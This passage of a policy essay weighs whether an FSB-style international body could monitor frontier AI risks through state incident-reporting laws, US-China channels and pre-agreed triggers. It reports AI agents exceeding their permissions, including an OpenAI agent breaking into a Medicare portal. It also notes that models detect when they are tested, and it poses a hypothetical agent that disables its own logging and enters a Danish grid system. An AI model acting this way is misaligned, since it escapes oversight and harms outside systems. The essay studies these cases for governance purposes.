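| Funding | The BIS hosts the secretariat | Not specified | Mostly from industry |

Hassabis's plan needs no treaty because it starts in one country, and he hopes that shared international standards will follow. But he reserves no seats for other governments, even though the tests could apply to their companies' models. Paul Martin objected to a similar exclusion from the Financial Stability Forum in 1999. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis and Amodei both want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

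The BIS could be blunt partly because it earned its own profits. If an AI monitoring body needs Google's money to test Google's models, its independence would be safer with a compulsory levy than with donations. New York's new AI law charges large developers for their own oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Five premises

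The case for copying the FSB, without giving the new body any enforcement power, depends on five claims:

1. Dangerous conditions in AI become visible before they cause serious harm.
2. The body can obtain the data that would reveal them.
3. Rival governments trust its judgement.
4. Its members have the legal power to act at home.
5. They have enough time to do so.

### Seeing the danger in advance

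For cyber attacks, the first premise looks fairly sound. Models' scores on the software-flaw test that the UN panel cites rose steeply within a year, so anyone following the results could have seen the growing danger. Smaller incidents also gave warning. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had taken unauthorised actions against outside systems. A monitoring body could study such cases as aviation investigators study near misses.

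Loss of control is harder to detect early. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Developers may also overlook incidents that have already happened. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

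As in finance, looking for vulnerabilities would be more realistic than predicting the shock. Without knowing which agent will escape next, a body could track how well developers contain their test agents, how capable those agents are, and how quickly hospitals and power companies repair their software.

### Getting the data

Much of the necessary information belongs to private companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so tests of those models could not have shown how it would behave.

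Hassabis suggests that companies share such information voluntarily at first. But a developer has the least reason to share a result that might delay a profitable release. A review shortly before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. Three American states have begun to require some disclosure.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally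 every three months.

Those summaries may be more useful for early warning than the incident reports, because they describe what could go wrong in systems that outsiders cannot see. Most incidents become reportable only after serious harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An incident is reportable if such a risk results in harm, or if a loss of control or the theft of a model leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which is reportable only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

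New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to disclose incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). New York and California define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A body combining their reports would therefore avoid some of the trouble the FSB had when its members used different definitions of AI.

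Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from January 2028 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Auditors may see documents that no regulator has, but they check compliance, so they can miss a danger that the company's safety plan doesn't cover. Illinois also protects employees who raise safety concerns, so people outside the company can also learn of dangers from them (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

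In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets these state laws as covering effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply to any model the states' residents can use. The laws would be much harder to enforce against a company with no American office.

The federal government might also replace the state reporting rules. A federal executive order has challenged state AI laws but does not override them by itself, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Both California and New York can accept federal reporting rules in place of their own. Federal rules could help an international body, since a federal agency can negotiate with foreign governments more easily than a state emergency office can.

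### Following one incident

Suppose in March 2027 a Californian company is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks. The model disables the software that records its actions, then enters the control system of a Danish electricity company. Nobody is hurt and the power stays on. The developer discovers the breach on 1 April. For simplicity, assume both states' reporting deadlines run from that day.

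| Stage | What state law provides | Where the information can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the breach | Large developers must publish how they identify incidents | The law sets no deadline for finding one, so the breach can sit unnoticed in old records |
| Classifying it | Deception of the developer counts if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The developer may decide that this case does not qualify |
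| Reporting it | New York should hear by 4 April and California by 16 April | The required report is only a "short and plain statement" with a date and a few other facts |
| Telling the federal government | California may pass the report on | Officials must consider trade secrets and national security, and may keep it |
| Telling Denmark or an international body | California's law lists neither as a recipient | Nobody has a duty to tell them |
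| Telling the public | California publishes an anonymised annual summary | An April incident may not appear until 2028, and then only as part of a total |

The information could therefore reach two state offices in about two weeks but take nine months or more to reach an international body. Even then, the body would not know which model was involved or how it got in. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist could not get them just by requesting them.

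The Medicare case suggests that the definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August at the latest. It emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare 29 days later, on 10 September, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute on 19 September. A 72-hour rule running from 12 August would have required a report by 15 August. But OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed personal records, and nobody was hurt, so the incident probably would not have met the American definition.

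Legislators could fix several of these problems without creating an inspectorate. They could make companies report serious near misses, let officials share those reports with named foreign regulators, and require developers to warn the government whose systems an agent has entered. An international body could then maintain a common reporting form and a list of officials who can be reached at any hour, neither of which requires enforcement power.

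Confidentiality would still be a problem. American authorities could not share some of their private credit data with the FSB, even though banking supervisors have worked together for decades. An AI body would probably have to start with less detail than its analysts wanted.

### Rival governments

The United States and China both belong to the FSB, so rivalry does not rule out a joint monitoring body. Both also want to avoid a banking crisis that could spread from one to the other. Bremmer and Suleyman doubt that the same is true of AI, because each government worries more about the other getting ahead than about the technology itself. If the body called a Chinese model dangerous, Chinese officials might suspect the United States of trying to slow down a competitor, and American officials might react similarly to a finding about an American model.

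In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still thought the steps were important. The two governments also used different names for the subject, with the White House calling it "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, and China's government calling it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

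By mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. For example, an agent that escaped from an American test and entered a Chinese power company's network might look to Beijing much like an American military operation.

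This danger gives both governments a reason to exchange facts even if they reject each other's opinions. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. An international body could help them define an incident and agree on what an alert should contain, although neither would yet accept its judgment of a particular model. The full version of the third premise therefore fails, but a body that began with this narrower job might earn some trust.

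### Who could act on a warning

Few countries have an AI regulator as powerful as a central bank that can order banks to hold more capital. State offices in California, New York and Illinois will receive reports, and the states can penalise developers who break the law, but none of these offices can represent the United States abroad. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, but its government was still planning dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027 when the Medicare breach became public.

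A body might not need many members with strong powers, because nearly all frontier developers are in a few countries. China's government already has considerable control over its technology companies. The European Union can fine developers under its AI Act. In 2026 the US government got Anthropic to restrict two models despite having no federal AI regulator. Some of the most important jurisdictions therefore have the power to act, but it is unclear which official would both attend the body's meetings and have the authority to use that power.

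Smaller countries would need different powers. Denmark can't stop a Californian company from training a model, but it can make its electricity companies repair their software and disconnect critical controls from the internet. A warning sent only to the governments of countries with AI developers would not prompt other countries to take these measures. The fourth premise is therefore partly true, if the body includes security agencies and infrastructure regulators as well as AI institutes.

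### Time to respond

The fifth premise is the weakest if the response has to be a new law. Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities was "probably only a few short years away". His company has an interest in that forecast, but recent progress makes it hard to dismiss. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, and governments take 18 months to turn a warning into a rule, that length will have grown by a factor of

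**2^(18 ÷ 7) ≈ 6 to 2^(18 ÷ 4) ≈ 23**

by the time the rule takes effect. Eighteen months would also be quick by the FSB's standards, since some of its fund reforms have taken more than a decade.

Governments can do other things much faster, such as asking a company to delay a release, warning hospitals about a flaw or limiting access to a model. The American government did some of this within weeks or months in 2026. Governments could save more time by agreeing on triggers beforehand, as some aid donors do for droughts. For example, members could promise that if any model passes a specified hacking test, its home government will ask for a 30-day delay and tell the other members the same day.

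Such triggers would need frequent revision. A hacking test that only one model can pass in January may be easy for a dozen by December, and developers may learn to train their models for it. Hassabis suggests updating the tests quarterly at first and keeping some of them secret from developers. Officials would have to accept some unnecessary delays, which would harm companies, but a 30-day delay is easier to reverse than a badly designed law.

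### The alternatives

Relying on a scientific panel alone would take little setup, since the UN already has one. A panel can establish that a danger is real, which may be the most urgent need while governments still disagree about whether it is. It is less useful once they agree and need to know which laboratory has the problem, because it has no right to see confidential test results.

An inspectorate with binding powers could overcome most of the obstacles in the Danish example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with a treaty, domestic regulation and an American-led partnership of allies. Bremmer and Suleyman object that AI is far easier to copy than a nuclear weapon and that private companies control it. The objection is strong for models that people can already download, but weaker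 for training the largest new ones, which takes huge numbers of chips. Bremmer and Suleyman also suggest monitoring chips and data centres.

The main difficulty for an inspectorate is getting governments to agree to it. WHO's members refused to let it investigate outbreaks without permission even after COVID-19, and AI laboratories hold commercial and military secrets that most hospitals don't. A treaty would probably provide the best information of any option, but it would require the most trust between rivals.

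Expanding the network of institutes would be easier. Its ten members already know how to test models, some have access to them before release, and the United States remains a member. They could add a common incident form and a promise to warn one another. China's absence is a serious gap. G7 governments have discussed an American-led coalition, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, but that would not bring China in. Most of the institutes test and advise rather than regulate, so each would need a reliable way to reach officials at home who can act.

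Finally, governments could choose not to create a new body. The FSB would cover finance, the American–Chinese channel would handle emergencies, and each country would improve its own laws. A new international body would take time to set up and would compete for a small number of experts. Many of the gaps in the Danish example are in national law, and Australia might have heard about the Medicare breach sooner if OpenAI had called the right official.

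But separate arrangements make it hard to notice patterns. Suppose four countries each receive one report of an agent entering a hospital's network. Each government may treat its report as an isolated accident and close the case. Somebody who reads all four may notice that the agents used the same method and warn hospitals in other countries. This is the best argument for an international body, and it depends on governments sharing individual reports rather than annual totals.

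The network of institutes could test with little effort whether governments will exchange incident reports. If ten governments on fairly good terms can do so for a year, they will have a tested reporting form and some experience to offer new members. Otherwise, they are unlikely to manage it in a larger body that includes China.

### Monitoring as an excuse

Some people will object that a monitoring body lets governments appear to act while they avoid harder decisions. A minister facing demands for binding rules can promise to wait for the body's next report. Developers may also support the body to delay such rules, since discussion among officials burdens them less than needing a licence they might not get. The FSB's record gives this objection some force, because a decade of monitoring did not get most members to supply full data on securities financing.

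The objection assumes that governments would otherwise do something stronger. Sometimes they would do nothing, and then monitoring at least leaves a record that opposition politicians and journalists can use. Information can also create pressure for binding rules. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN after the public learned about it. The case strengthened his government's argument for new legislation. But the pressure came from the public disclosure of a specific incident, and a confidential report to a committee might have had no such effect.

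Hassabis's proposal includes a partial answer, because his voluntary reviews are supposed to become compulsory once the tests have proved reliable. But he sets no date, and a company that dislikes the results can always argue that the tests need more work. Governments could set a date in the founding agreement and list the findings that would oblige each member to act or publish its reasons for not acting.
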